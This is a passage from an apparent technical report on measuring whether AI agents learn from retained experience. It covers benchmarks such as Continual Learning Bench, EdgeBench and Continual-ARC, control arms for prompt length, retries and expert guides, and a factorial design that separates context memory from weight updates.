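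Each system went through each stream five times, often with the tasks in a different order, except that Codex generally had only one run because of its cost. Asawa and colleagues report these normalized gains for the two models that they tested most widely:

| How the system keeps experience | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain context | 25.4% | 20.1% |
| Claude Code or Codex | 23.9% | 14.6% |
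| Mem0 | not tested | 20.2% |
| Notepad | 18.2% | 7.8% |
| ACE | not tested | 8.6% |

The 25.4% was the highest of any system, but it averages very different results. The published totals imply that the same system closed about 71% of the gap in sales forecasting and only 3% in poker. Some gains were negative. Over 120 hands of poker, Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds (the standard unit of betting) without notes from earlier hands and 115 with them.

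Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context outperforms systems dedicated to managing memory. The results clearly support this for the notepad and for ACE, which was also the most expensive system at about $63 per run. They don't support it for Mem0, which matched plain context on gain with the same model but had a lower reward. The length of the task sequences may also favour plain context. In *Beyond Static Intelligence*, a talk about the benchmark, Asawa (2026) points out that the sequences are of medium length and may not have pushed plain context to its limits. An agent that works for months will fill its context window many times over.

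In late November 2026, the public leaderboard from Asawa and colleagues still listed the same twelve systems, but their average gains had changed somewhat. Plain context and Claude Code, both with Sonnet 4.6, shared the top gain of 24.1%. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 was now ahead of plain context, by 22.4% to 18.9%. The radio stream results were identical to the paper's, so part of the change may come from how the leaderboard combines the streams. Whatever the cause, the order of systems with similar gains doesn't seem very reliable.

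Another weakness is that Asawa and colleagues ran each stateless baseline only once, reasoning that task order can't affect an agent that keeps nothing. But a model can answer the same question differently on different attempts. The published margins of error for gain include the variation between stateful runs but not this randomness in the baseline (a later section covers confidence intervals).

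### When the gain comes from a failing baseline

An agent can show a gain over its stateless copy even if its own scores don't rise. Sonnet 4.6 with plain context averaged 0.38 over the 40 database questions, while its stateless copy averaged 0.16. The copy's score often fell to zero, which happens when an agent answers wrongly or runs out of queries. The agent with memory avoided many of these failures, and Asawa and colleagues attribute the gain in this stream more to the copy's drops to zero than to steady improvement by the agent.

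The agent still benefited from its experience. But one early lesson, such as the tables' names, could produce this kind of gain on every later question even if the agent learned nothing more. In the sales stream, the agent's score had risen by the third forecast and then stayed high, while the baseline remained erratic. Plotting both scores for each task shows which of these patterns produced an average.

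Guan and colleagues also compute scores over only the tasks where both runs produced a valid output. GPT-4o, an older model, gained 0.127 on their healthcare tasks overall but only 0.026 on this smaller set. Most of its gain therefore seems to have come from producing valid outputs more often, which is important for an evaluator interested in medical reasoning.

### Stability and plasticity

Asawa and colleagues also split the gain to separate retaining old lessons from picking up new ones. Their streams have phases. In poker, for instance, the agent plays three kinds of opponent over five phases, two of which bring back an opponent from earlier. On the first task of a phase, the agent has no feedback about the new conditions and has to rely on what it learned before. The gain on these opening tasks makes up the stability part, and the gain on all other tasks makes up the plasticity part.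 In symbols,

stability = f × (average gain on opening tasks) / (maximum − stateless)

plasticity = (1 − f) × (average gain on other tasks) / (maximum − stateless)

where f is the share of tasks that open a phase. The two parts add up to the normalized gain.

These numbers are easy to misread because f is usually small. Suppose an evaluator splits the database stream at the migration, so that only questions 1 and 21 open a phase and f is 0.05. The stateless agent averages 0.40. The agent with memory gains nothing on question 1, when it has no experience yet, and 0.30 on every other question, including question 21, the first after the migration. Its stability is 0.05 × 0.15/0.60, or about 1%, even though it lost nothing at the migration. Its plasticity is 0.95 × 0.30/0.60, or about 48%. Stability and plasticity are useful for comparing two systems on the same stream, but their relative size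 within one system mostly reflects how many phases the designer included.

The plasticity part also contains some retention. If the agent uses a fact from question 5 to answer question 30, the benefit counts as plasticity because question 30 doesn't open a phase.

The systems differed considerably. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the most stable gains, while plain context and Claude Code adapted best within a phase. ACE and GPT-5.4 with plain context showed almost no stability. Some of the failures can be seen in the logs. In the sales stream, one agent decided from a single score that it had predicted too many sales of a bed frame in New York, and it submitted an almost flat forecast for the next five years. After the next score, it decided the opposite and predicted growth of about 16% a year, without combining the evidence from the two scores. In the survival studies, an agent had relevant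 notes from earlier studies but dismissed the patient groups in question as belonging to a different schema. It submitted the same three survival figures for 28 of the 36 groups.

All twelve systems keep their experience only as text, so their gains must have come through the context. The gain scores alone could not show this, because the formula could also give 25% for an agent that trained an adapter after every task, provided that the baseline started each task with the original weights. Mirtaheri and colleagues, who do train weights, compare the two routes on four task streams of their own.

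### Five other ways to set up the comparison

Five other benchmarks from 2026 use task streams, but they don't all measure the same thing. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) varies the stream to find which kinds of sequence reveal differences between memory designs. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) consists of professional assignments in which an agent has to pass one level to reach the next. The other three compare agents that keep their experience with agents that start afresh.

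| Source | Tasks | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Shu and colleagues | Coding, online research and language reasoning | Streams with planned reuse and streams without it |
| Guan and colleagues | 100 tasks in each of five fields, such as law and finance | Retained and reset agents, plus an agent that keeps its context but writes no skills |
| *Continual Learning Exam* | 120 sequences of five levels, covering 89 professional roles | One submission per level, and two with feedback in between |
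| Qin and colleagues | Nine families of three to five machine-learning problems | Retained and reset agents with the same time limit |
| Froger and colleagues | Phone-assistant and software tasks, up to 40 per session | Retained and reset agents on unchanged tasks |

Guan and colleagues found that retained experience raised the average score in 13 of 15 combinations of model and field, and by 0.071 overall. On six of these combinations, they also compared three kinds of agent. Reset agents averaged 0.469, agents that retained only context and feedback averaged 0.585, and agents that also maintained a library of skills averaged 0.582. The library added nothing on average, though it helped on tasks that required an exact answer. Without the agents that retained only context and feedback, readers might easily have credited the whole gain to the skills. In a comment on *ContinualSkillBench*,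 the team also reports a preliminary result in which retrieving past attempts did worse than keeping everything in the context.

The two-submission comparison in *Continual Learning Exam* measures the effect of giving an agent feedback after a failed submission and letting it try again. This isn't gain in the sense used here, because the agent keeps its notes and skills in both conditions, with its weights frozen. Across 17 systems, feedback and a second try raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points. The second try departs from test-then-train scoring because the agent has already seen feedback on the same task. Passing a level also gives the agent access to the next one. The 5.3 points could therefore include some learning that carried over to later levels, but the comparison can't isolate it.

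Current agents still have room to improve on the exam. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and completed all five in 23.3% of the sequences. The exam would also allow a proper baseline, because an evaluator can start an agent at any level and supply the files it needs from earlier levels. Running a fresh agent on each level this way would separate the effect of what an agent remembers from the effect of the files it has already produced.

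Qin and colleagues tested newer models than those in *Continual Learning Bench*, including Opus 5, GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi K3. Agents had 30 minutes for each machine-learning problem, and the researchers tracked each agent's best solution so far throughout. All five agents found good solutions sooner when they kept their experience. After a quarter of the time, they led the reset agents by an average of 24.0 points out of 100, but by the end the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points. Only Sonnet 4.6 finished substantially better with its experience than without it, by 7.6 points. Much of the early lead came from reaching a first working solution faster. When the researchers started the clock at that first solution and subtracted its score, the advantage of retained experience disappeared for every agent.

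They also ran one stream in which each agent started every problem afresh and received only summary cards about earlier experiments, taken from either the same stream or an unrelated one. Cards from the same stream improved the first solution for three of four agents, by 2.6 to 5.9 points, but slowed their search. For Sonnet 4.6, they made the first solution worse but sped up the search. Most of these comparisons rest on a single pair of runs, so the differences between agents are only suggestive.

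Froger and colleagues found even less benefit in task success. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 stayed close to their scores in separate sessions, while DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9 percentage points on average. Some of the damage came from reusing work without checking it. One agent wrote a script that stopped after fetching 130 contacts, and later tasks inherited the limit because the script stayed on disk. Across the three models, runs that used scripts with a fixed limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs with scripts that checked they had retrieved everything. On the software tasks, all three models also did worse with a context window of a million tokens than with one of 200,000.

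But retained experience did change how the agents worked. They produced 20 to 60% fewer output tokens, and on the software tasks they inspected fewer files before making their first edit. Whether this counts as a gain depends on how a benchmark is scored. The database and software streams in *Continual Learning Bench* reward an agent for using fewer steps, so an agent that succeeds equally often with less exploration shows a gain there. The same agent would show no gain under the scoring used by Froger and colleagues, which counts only success. In these experiments, including those of Qin and colleagues, experience saved effort more reliably than it improved the final result, so evaluators need to say whether a gain means less effort or better results.

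All five benchmarks keep the model's weights fixed while the agent works through a stream of tasks, so they can't show whether weight updates would do better. Froger and colleagues come closest by training a smaller model with reinforcement learning inside long sessions before testing it. On software tasks, which it hadn't seen in training, retaining experience then lowered its score by 6.0 percentage points, compared with 21.9 for a copy trained on separate tasks. The model's weights affected how well it used the lessons in its context, even though they stored none from the test stream.

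### Whether existing benchmarks can be chained

Asawa and colleagues say that their three conditions rule out the easiest way to build a stream, which is to put tasks from an existing benchmark in a row. Their reason is that benchmark designers usually make tasks diverse and independent. In his talk, Asawa gives the example of problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Solving one needn't help with the next, whatever their order. Models may also have seen similar problems in training, which leaves less to learn during deployment.

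The experiments with *AGENTCL* support this objection. Shu and colleagues compared streams in which later tasks could reuse earlier solutions, evidence or procedures with naive streams that offered no such guarantee. Results for different memory designs barely differed on the naive streams, but differed more clearly on the streams with planned reuse. An evaluator who had used only naive streams might have concluded that the choice of memory design mattered little.

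Froger and colleagues chain existing tasks because, they argue, a sequence built to reward learning can't show whether keeping a session open helps or hurts on ordinary work. Leaving the tasks and grading unchanged also lets them compare every result with a run of the same task in isolation. Each sequence stays within a single user's phone or a single code repository, so the agent can learn about its surroundings even if nobody designed the tasks to build on one another.

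Guan and colleagues take an intermediate approach. They start with about 30,000 tasks from existing benchmarks, use a language model to judge which skills each requires, and order them so that earlier tasks may help with later ones. On average, the five preceding tasks cover 25.7% of the skills a task needs, only modestly more than the 20.4% they cover when the same tasks are in random order. Most of the overlap comes from choosing tasks in the same field.

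Asawa and colleagues are also less strict in practice than in principle. Their software stream takes 19 bug reports from two repositories in SWE-bench, an existing benchmark. They selected reports from a limited period and kept them in blocks so that knowledge of the code could carry over. A task's source therefore seems to matter less than whether it shares an environment with the tasks around it and whether the designer has checked that earlier tasks help with later ones. The objection remains strong for independent problems such as those in the AIME.

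The rest of the disagreement is about what the evaluator wants to know. A purpose-built stream tests whether an agent can learn when the tasks contain something to learn, so a gain near zero counts against the agent. A chained stream estimates how much retained experience helps on tasks that nobody arranged for learning. A gain near zero may then only mean that the tasks had little in common. A company deciding whether to give its database agent a memory could replay last month's questions in their original order, and also run a purpose-built stream such as the one with the migration. If memory helps on the purpose-built stream but not on the company's own questions, a better memory system is unlikely to help much.

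## Ruling out longer prompts, extra attempts and extra computation

When an agent beats its stateless baseline, part of its lead may come from something other than learning. Suppose the sales-database agent has 8,000 tokens of notes in its prompt for every question, while its stateless copy has none. The agent reads more text before it answers, sees more examples of accepted queries, and has had feedback on more attempts. It probably also uses more computation, because the model has to write the notes and process them on every question. An evaluator can give the copy each of these advantages without the agent's experience and measure how much of the gain remains.

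The following numbers are invented. Five versions of the agent, which experimenters call arms, answer the same long series of questions.

| Arm | Correct answers | Lead of the agent with its own notes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing carried over | 60% | 15 points |
| Unrelated text as long as the notes | 62% | 13 points |
| Notes from work on another database | 66% | 9 points |
| Nothing carried over, but three attempts per question | 70% | 5 points |
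| Its own notes | 75% | – |

Unrelated text adds 2 points, which leaves 13 of the 15 unexplained. Notes from another database contain no facts about this one, but they show the format of a good query and remind the agent to check column names. The comparison with those notes suggests that about 9 points depend on what the agent knows about this particular database. In the fourth arm, the copy uses the tokens that the notes would have taken up to make two more attempts, then submits its most common answer. The agent scores 5 points higher with its own notes than with these extra attempts.

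The three effects can overlap, so subtracting all of them from the gain would be a mistake. The notes from another database are also extra text, so their 6 points include whatever the extra text contributed. Retries may correct some of the same errors that the notes prevent. The score of 70% means that the company could have had 10 of the 15 points without any memory, not that two thirds of the notes' benefit came from computation.

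### Irrelevant text of equal length

The filler has to resemble the notes in everything except usefulness, with the same number of tokens, the same place in the context and similar formatting. Records of an unrelated job work better than random characters because random characters don't resemble anything an agent normally reads. If the notes grow from question to question, the filler should grow with them.

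The main danger is that filler can lower the score. Shen, Zha and colleagues (2026) found in *Decocted Experience Improves Test-Time Inference in LLM Agents* that adding more whole past attempts to the context could make an agent worse once the input became very long. Anthropic limits how much memory it loads at the start of a session for a similar reason. Loading too much uses up tokens and makes the model worse at following instructions, according to *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's research. If filler lowered the copy's score from 60% to 55%, the agent with notes would lead it by 20 points, which is more than the original gain. The evaluator should therefore report the copy's score with and without filler.

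Another way to control for length is to compare different records of the same kind of work. Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, did this with agents that repeatedly try to improve a single solution, either an entry in a machine-learning competition or a program that should run faster on a graphics chip. The agents had 100 attempts at each competition and 50 at each program, with a score after every attempt. The context could not exceed 32,000 tokens, so the harness had to select what to keep from earlier attempts.

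| What the harness keeps | Average prompt | Later attempts that set a new best score |
|---|---|---|
| The latest attempts in full | 18,400 tokens | 10.2% |
| A running summary and the latest attempts | 12,100 tokens | 9.7% |
| A short record of every attempt, which the agent can expand | 12,100 tokens | 12.0% |

"Later" here means after the first tenth of a run. Before that, when there was little history to manage, all three methods set a new best on 35 to 36% of attempts. They differed only as experience accumulated. The method with short records, which Tam and colleagues call folding, did better than the baseline even though its prompt was about a third shorter, so a longer prompt can't explain its lead. A shorter prompt can't explain it either, because the running summary used the same number of tokens as folding and did slightly worse than the baseline. Folding gave the agent access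 to an average of 42 past attempts, versus about 6 in the baseline. It also had the best final score with all three models on both benchmarks, 8.6% above the baseline on average.

This is good evidence that what the text contains matters more than its length. It doesn't show how much experience itself helps, since all three agents had some record of their past. The token counts also cover only the prompt for the model that writes each solution. Folding uses extra computation to summarize attempts and choose which ones to expand, so the runs had the same number of attempts but not the same total computation.

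### Lessons from elsewhere, shuffled lessons and false ones

A model may ignore obviously irrelevant text but still act on advice from a different task. To control for this, evaluators can give the agent notes from another environment, which match its own notes in tone, format and general advice but lack facts about the current environment.

Shen and colleagues ran a version of this test on competition mathematics. Their agent had a store of lessons that it had written after solving earlier problems. For each new problem, they compared the lessons most similar to it with lessons drawn at random from the store. They measured the information gain of a context c for a problem x:

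I = H(Y | x) − H(Y | x, c)

H is the uncertainty in the model's output Y, estimated from the probabilities the model assigns to its own tokens. A positive value means the lessons made the output more predictable. The average was 172.2 for relevant lessons and 97.2 for random ones, and the value was higher for relevant lessons on 76% of the samples.

So random lessons produced more than half of the effect. An evaluator who had compared relevant lessons only with an empty context would have credited the whole effect to relevance. But information gain is a poor substitute for a test score, because a model can become more certain of a wrong answer. Uncertainty also had a correlation of 0.91 with output length, so the measure may mostly reflect how much the model wrote. These results therefore don't show whether relevant lessons beat random ones by a similar margin in accuracy.

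The result also depends on how similar the source of the foreign notes is to the agent's own job. The random lessons in this test were still about mathematics, and some of them probably helped. For an agent that works with a sales database, notes from another sales database would share a lot with its own, while notes from poker would share almost nothing. If the foreign notes come from a very similar job, the control removes some real learning along with the general advice. An evaluator with enough money can run the control with both similar and distant notes.

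Shuffling keeps the agent's own words but breaks the link between each lesson and its subject. In the database case, the evaluator could file the lesson about prices under reviews and the lesson about reviews under prices, which would keep the notes' length and format the same. Scrambling the word order is a cruder test because it turns the notes into nonsense, which has the same problems as filler. Shuffling can be too weak a test if the agent reads its whole folder for every question, because it will find the lesson about prices wherever it is filed.

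To create false lessons, the evaluator changes a fact in the agent's notes, such as the name of the table that holds current revenue. If the score then falls below the baseline, the agent must have acted on its notes. Notes that become outdated provide a natural version of this experiment. In the earlier test of changing facts, the agent that only added to its memory did worse than the agent with no memory, so the old notes evidently affected what it did.

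The size of such a fall is a poor measure of how much true notes help. A false table name might make the agent fail the whole question, while the right name would only have spared it one query. If there is no fall, the agent may have ignored the note, or it may have checked the note, found the error and carried on. Newer models seem more likely to check. 杨 reports that on the database questions from *Continual Learning Bench*, the older Sonnet 4.6 wrote down guesses it hadn't tested, while Opus 5 kept tested rules, past answers and warnings about traps. An evaluator could put errors into each kind of entry separately. If false past answers hurt performance as much as false rules, the agent was probably reusing answers as well as applying what it had worked out.

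### Remembered examples and expert guides

Some of an agent's gain can come from keeping worked examples that it would otherwise have to obtain again. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) separates this from gains that come from learning the rule behind the examples. The benchmark uses ARC puzzles, in which a hidden rule turns one coloured grid into another. Each of 25 puzzles comes up eight times, with long gaps in between and a new input grid each time, so the agent cannot reuse a saved answer.

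The agent can submit a grid, and learns only whether it was right, or it can ask for a demonstration of the rule. Each wrong submission and each demonstration costs one point, up to eight of each. An agent that fails the puzzle pays the full 16 however it got there. After 200 rounds, the experimenters freeze the agent and test it on new inputs for the same puzzles and on 100 puzzles it has never met. The main result is the share of spending saved:

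S = (U₀ − U) / U₀

Here U is how much of its budget the agent uses, and U₀ is how much the same agent uses when the experimenters wipe its memory before each puzzle. An agent that uses 30% of the budget, against 40% with its memory wiped, has an S of 0.25. Because S measures the relative reduction, even a drop from 2% of the budget to 1% gives an S of 0.50, so it's best to look at U and U₀ as well.

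One comparison system only stores the demonstrations it has paid for, without any rules, and shows them again at no charge when the same puzzle returns. On familiar puzzles it still saved 0.37 with Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, and 0.44 with the stronger GLM-5.3 Flash. On unfamiliar puzzles it saved nothing. If it were compared only with its wiped copy, it could look like a fairly good learner.

The agents with a real memory did worse. In an agent framework called prime-agent, Qwen saved nothing measurable and GLM saved 0.25 over three runs, less than the simple cache saved with the same model. Each figure is relative to that system's own wiped copy, so the gap between GLM's saving and the cache's is only approximate. GLM's 0.25 would have looked like respectable evidence of learning without the cache for comparison.

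An expert-written guide serves as a control for whether the agent's experience gave it anything that an engineer couldn't have written down on the first day. In the invented example, a two-page guide by the database's administrator might take the stateless copy to 74%, only one point below the result with the agent's notes. That would show that the company had a cheaper way to get nearly the same benefit. The agent might still have learned, because it could have discovered the same facts for itself. The control is unfair to the agent if the expert has already seen the test questions, and too lenient if the guide is vague.

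Lenton and colleagues used expert guidance mainly to find out why the memories had failed. The guidance told the agent to write a Python program for each puzzle, check it against the demonstrations, store it, and run it when the puzzle came back. GLM then saved 0.74 on familiar puzzles. A newer model, GPT-6 Luna, saved between 0.62 and 0.72 in three different frameworks, none of which had measurably helped it when used with their own instructions. Asking only for generous note-taking worked in just one of the three, where it saved 0.42. The frameworks could evidently store and reuse a rule, but the agents seldom did so without being told how. Most of the improvement from 0.25 to 0.74 is therefore due to the person who wrote the procedure, even though the agent wrote the programs.

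The same problem affects one of Anthropic's results. In one experiment, Lorica reports, an older model's score rose from 0.364 to 0.641 after it received more explicit instructions. Older models sometimes had to be told to read their notes, test their assumptions and save what they had verified. Testing assumptions may help even an agent with no notes, so giving the same instructions to an agent with an empty notes folder would show how much of the rise depended on experience. Instructions can also reduce the benefit of memory, as 杨 reports happened when Claude was forced to record only its failures.

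A guide is equally useful as a control when the weights are trained. In another part of *Continual-ARC*, GLM acted as a teacher, reading the expert guidance and showing how it would have replied in the situations Qwen reached. The experimenters then trained an adapter for Qwen on those replies. The trained Qwen solved 47 to 52 of the 100 unfamiliar puzzles in each run of the test, compared with 13 to 26 before training. But the untrained Qwen was bad at operating the framework. In one comparison, it solved 18 puzzles in the framework and 31 in a plain loop with no tools. Given the expert guidance as text, it solved 22 to 33 in the framework.

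Using the midpoint of each range, the trained model solved about 30 more puzzles than the original model and about 22 more than the original model with the guide. Some of the apparent gain in puzzle-solving was the ability to work the software. Lenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion, and the gain of about 22 over the guided model supports their view that training also taught something more general. None of the frameworks with a text memory improved measurably on unfamiliar puzzles.

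These results are tentative because most runs used small models and the easiest of the benchmark's three tracks. Some of prime-agent's built-in skills, including the one that refines its memory, failed to load, which may have hurt its performance. Lenton's employer also builds agent systems, though none of the three frameworks in the test. These limitations don't affect the case for including a simple cache among the controls.

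### The same budget spent on more attempts

An agent can reach a better result by trying more often, even if it learns nothing between tries. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent has a 0.3 probability of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in six attempts is 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88%. Real agents gain less from retries, because a model that misunderstands a task tends to misunderstand it the same way each time. If an agent always solves 60 questions out of 100 and never solves the other 40, retries add nothing.

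The formula also assumes that a successful attempt can be recognized. In best-of-n sampling, the agent makes n attempts and a selector picks one. A selector with access to the answer key will make retries look far better than they would be for a deployed agent that has to vote among its own answers. A fair comparison uses the selector that would be available in deployment.

ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) contains the clearest comparison of experience with retries. The benchmark has 134 long tasks, such as speeding up a large codebase or reconstructing a published physics result, and agents work on each for at least 12 hours. They can submit their work to a hidden judge at any time and receive a score or comments. The reported result is the agent's best score so far. For every model tested, this score, averaged over all tasks, follows a smooth S-shaped curve against the logarithm of time.

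An agent's best score so far can't go down, so a rise in it doesn't prove that the agent is learning. In one 12-hour run, GPT-5.5 made 224 submissions, but only 27 improved its best score by at least a tenth of a percentage point. The experimenters therefore tested Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks in two ways, with the same 12 hours for each. In one, it worked continuously and kept its files and feedback. In the other, it made six fresh attempts of two hours each, and only the best result counted. The continuous runs scored 43.0 points and the fresh attempts 36.1.

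So 6.9 points remain after controlling for repeated sampling. The control is fairly demanding, because the hidden judge's scores determined which of the six attempts counted. But the continuous agent kept its half-finished work as well as its knowledge of what had failed, so experience isn't the only difference between the two forms. On a task that needs five hours of building, an agent that loses everything after two hours will do badly even if there is little to learn. An additional arm could start a new agent every two hours with the best work so far but no history. The gap between its score and the continuous agent's would be a better estimate of how much the experience helped.

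The two forms were also matched on hours, not tokens. A continuous agent usually has a much fuller context, so the model may have processed far more text in the same time. Computation has no single natural unit here. *EdgeBench* equalizes time, Tam and colleagues equalize attempts, and *Continual-ARC* counts feedback, but not thinking, against the agent. An evaluator should equalize the resource that is scarce in the intended use and report the others.

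The total computation should include what the agent uses to maintain its memory. If the database agent uses two million tokens to review its notes after every 100 questions, that adds 20,000 tokens per question, which might be enough for another attempt at each one. Training also adds computation, and a later section deals with unequal amounts of it.

Experience can also reduce the work an agent does. Froger and colleagues' agents produced fewer output tokens when they kept their history, as the previous section described. In that case extra output can't explain a gain, though the computation used to read the history still might. Doing less work can also explain a loss. *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026), a blog post about *Continual-ARC*, reports that at the model's lowest effort setting, one framework ran code 2.7 times per puzzle with its memory on and 15.4 times with it off. Memory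 may have hurt performance there because the agent stopped working things out. It is sensible to measure what the experienced agent uses and give the copy the same amount.

*EdgeBench* also reports, without the restart control, that the improvement within two hours on 18 tasks grew about eightfold across models released between September 2025 and April 2026. The experimenters chose tasks on which all the models started at a similar level, and they showed that newer models turned a larger share of their submissions into improvements. Both facts make it less likely that newer models improved more simply because they submitted more often. But a model whose independent attempts are better and more varied would also improve its best score faster, even if it used feedback no better. Distinguishing better attempts from better use of feedback would require fresh restarts for each model.

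### A larger window without new experience

A larger context window can raise an agent's score even when the agent has learned nothing new. An evaluator who adds a memory system and a larger window at the same time can't tell which one helped without a control run that changes only the window.

*EdgeBench* compares Opus 4.8 agents with context windows of 200,000 and 1,000,000 tokens on 42 tasks, using the same files and harness. The agent with the larger window scored 5.8 points higher after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve. The gap from this difference in configuration is nearly as large as the 6.9-point gap between continuous work and restarts, although the two gaps were measured on different sets of tasks.

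The larger window's lead shrank slightly as the runs got longer. If the larger window helped mainly by holding more accumulated experience, its lead should have grown, because the smaller window had to drop or summarize more. Perhaps most of the benefit came from keeping the current piece of work in view, or perhaps the smaller-window agent caught up by writing more to its files, but we can't tell which from the averages.

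A larger window doesn't always help either, as Froger and colleagues found on software tasks. The effect seems to depend on the model, the harness and the task, so an evaluator can't reuse a correction from another experiment. Giving both arms of a comparison the same window largely removes the problem, except when the experienced agent fills its window and has to compact the current task while its copy still has room.

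### Checking that the agent retrieved and used its experience

If a gain remains under these controls, evaluators still need to show how the stored lesson could plausibly have led to the better answer. The agent must have written the lesson, the harness must have put it into the context, and the lesson must have changed what the agent did. Evaluators can use logs to determine whether the first two happened.

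Lenton and colleagues examined what three frameworks had stored with GPT-6 Luna and found a different fault in each. Prime-agent kept an entry after the session only if the agent marked it as global, and the agent never did. Openclaw never moved anything into its long-term memory. Hermes-agent loaded its skills every time a puzzle returned, but they contained general advice that made no difference to spending. None of the three kept the demonstrations it had paid for. With GLM, prime-agent did keep a rule for every puzzle, but it selected entries before it knew which puzzle was coming, so it usually didn't load the right rule. An evaluator who saw only the score could not have told these failures apart, and each needs a different fix.

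The average number of stored lessons an agent retrieves can also help show whether those lessons explain its gains. In the experiments by Tam and colleagues, the agent chose which lessons to read before each attempt. The open model gpt-oss-120b chose between 6 and 7 on average, while gpt-6-sol chose 0.5 to 0.6, so at least 40% of gpt-6-sol's attempts must have used no stored lesson. Most of any improvement on those attempts must have come from something else, such as the record of past attempts.

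But the presence of a lesson in the context when the agent succeeded doesn't show that the lesson helped. The blog post on *Continual-ARC* groups hermes-agent's returns to familiar puzzles by what the agent retrieved from memory. It solved the puzzle on 52% of the 46 returns where it retrieved something naming that puzzle, and on 81% of the other 129. The agent may have written specific notes mostly about the puzzles it found hardest, so this gap doesn't show that the notes did harm. Similarly, notes that agents retrieve mostly on easy tasks can appear to help even if they have no effect.

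The way around this is to run the same task with and without the retrieved notes. Liang, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *UPLIFTMEM*, define the uplift of a set of memories S on a task c as

y = U(c, S) − U(c, ∅)

where U scores how well the run went, with a bonus for low cost, and ∅ means no memories. The agent is the same in both runs and its weights don't change. They illustrate the need for this with a request for a waterproof backpack under $60. Without memory, the agent buys one for $49. With a relevant-looking recommendation from its memory, it buys one for $89. A log would show a successful retrieval, and the agent did use what it retrieved, but the uplift is negative.

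Liang and colleagues measure whole sets of memories because memories interact. If two notes both name the revenue table, deleting just one changes nothing, so an evaluator who tested each deletion separately would conclude that neither note mattered. Deleting both would show their effect. Each comparison also needs several repetitions, because the same agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next.

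Their system uses these paired runs to train a component that decides which memories to retrieve, if any. On a benchmark of when to rely on memory, this component raised the share of correct decisions from 41.7% to 66.5% with one small model and from 44.4% to 68.8% with another, while the stored memories and the model that acted on them stayed the same. A company that saw a similar rise after an upgrade might think its agent had learned more from its work, when the agent had only become better at choosing among memories it already had.

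An evaluator can check whether an agent uses a note by making a small edit that doesn't change whether its answers are correct. Suppose the database has two identical copies of the revenue table, and a note recommends the first. The evaluator changes the note to recommend the second and runs the same questions again. If the agent's queries move to the second copy, it is following the note, and if they don't, it is probably relying on something else. Since the answers are equally correct either way, this test can't show that the note improves them. The evaluator also needs the runs with and without notes, which measure the benefit but not how it came about.

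## Varying context and weights separately and together

The controls in the previous section mostly don't change the model's weights. If an agent also trains on its own work, its notes and its new weights can both contribute to the same correct answer, and comparing it with a stateless copy measures only their combined effect. A factorial design separates the two effects by testing the agent with and without each. One copy of the sales-database agent carries nothing over between questions. A second keeps its past attempts in the context, a third trains an adapter after each question but never sees its past attempts again, and a fourth does both. All four start from the same model and get the same questions in the same order, with feedback from the same source.

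Call the four scores S₀ (neither), S_C (context only), S_W (weights only) and S_CW (both). Context alone gains S_C − S₀, and weight updates alone gain S_W − S₀. The difference between the combined gain and the sum of these two is the interaction:

interaction = S_CW − S_C − S_W + S₀

The interaction between the context and weight changes is zero if their separate gains add up. It is negative if the gains overlap, for example because a note and an adapter both help the agent find the moved revenue table. It is positive if each change makes the other more useful, for example because training teaches the agent to open notes it used to ignore. An evaluator needs all four arms to calculate the interaction.

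### An experiment with all four arms

Mirtaheri and colleagues, most of whom work at Apple, ran a full version of this design in November 2026. They used Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, on 109 tasks from existing benchmarks.

| Environment | Tasks | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 22 | Fixes bugs in xarray, a Python library |
| Apps | 21 | Writes code that operates a simulated suite of apps, mainly its file system |
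| Laboratory | 22 | Measures temperatures and melting points in a text-based simulation |
| Database | 44 | Repairs faulty queries on one financial database |

Each environment forms its own stream of tasks, and every agent goes through each stream in five random orders. On each task, the agent makes 16 separate attempts, all with the same context and weights. The experimenters score these attempts before the agent can learn from them, so the score measures only what the agent carried over from earlier tasks. The agent then makes at least one more round of 16 attempts at the same task to gain more experience, but these don't count towards the score. No agent sees a reference solution or gets help from a stronger model.

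The agents that adapt through context replay whole past attempts, including the actions, results and grader's feedback, without summarizing or searching them. They have room for about 76,000 tokens of these attempts. Four context policies combine two options for which attempts to keep with two for what to do when the space runs out. The agent keeps either the best attempt from every round, even if it failed, or at most one successful attempt per task. When the space runs out, the agent drops the oldest attempts to fit new ones under a first-in, first-out (FIFO) rule, or adds nothing more for the rest of the stream under a rule called Prefix.

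The two weight-update rules are GRPO and SDPO, and each trains one adapter throughout the stream. In GRPO, the strength of the training signal depends on how far an attempt's reward is from its round's average. If 4 of 16 attempts to fix a software bug succeed, the average is 0.25, so training pushes towards each success with a strength of 0.75 and away from each failure with a strength of 0.25. In SDPO, the better-informed teacher's weights also change, moving 1% of the way towards the student's after each training step.

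Four context policies, two training rules and the eight combinations of them make 14 mechanisms. With the stateless baseline, four environments and five orders, that comes to 300 runs. These are the average success rates, with each environment counting equally:

| What the context keeps | Weights fixed | SDPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8% | 27.1% | 37.0% |
| Best attempts, FIFO | 46.3% | 44.9% | 47.4% |
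| Successes only, FIFO | 47.9% | 49.0% | 50.3% |
| Best attempts, Prefix | 43.5% | 44.5% | 49.8% |
| Successes only, Prefix | 49.4% | 48.2% | 51.6% |

Every context policy did better on its own than either training rule on its own. Adding GRPO raised the average under all four policies, while adding SDPO raised it under two and lowered it under the other two. So a hybrid agent isn't always better than one that only keeps its experience in context, and whether it is depends heavily on the training rule.

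### Dividing the credit

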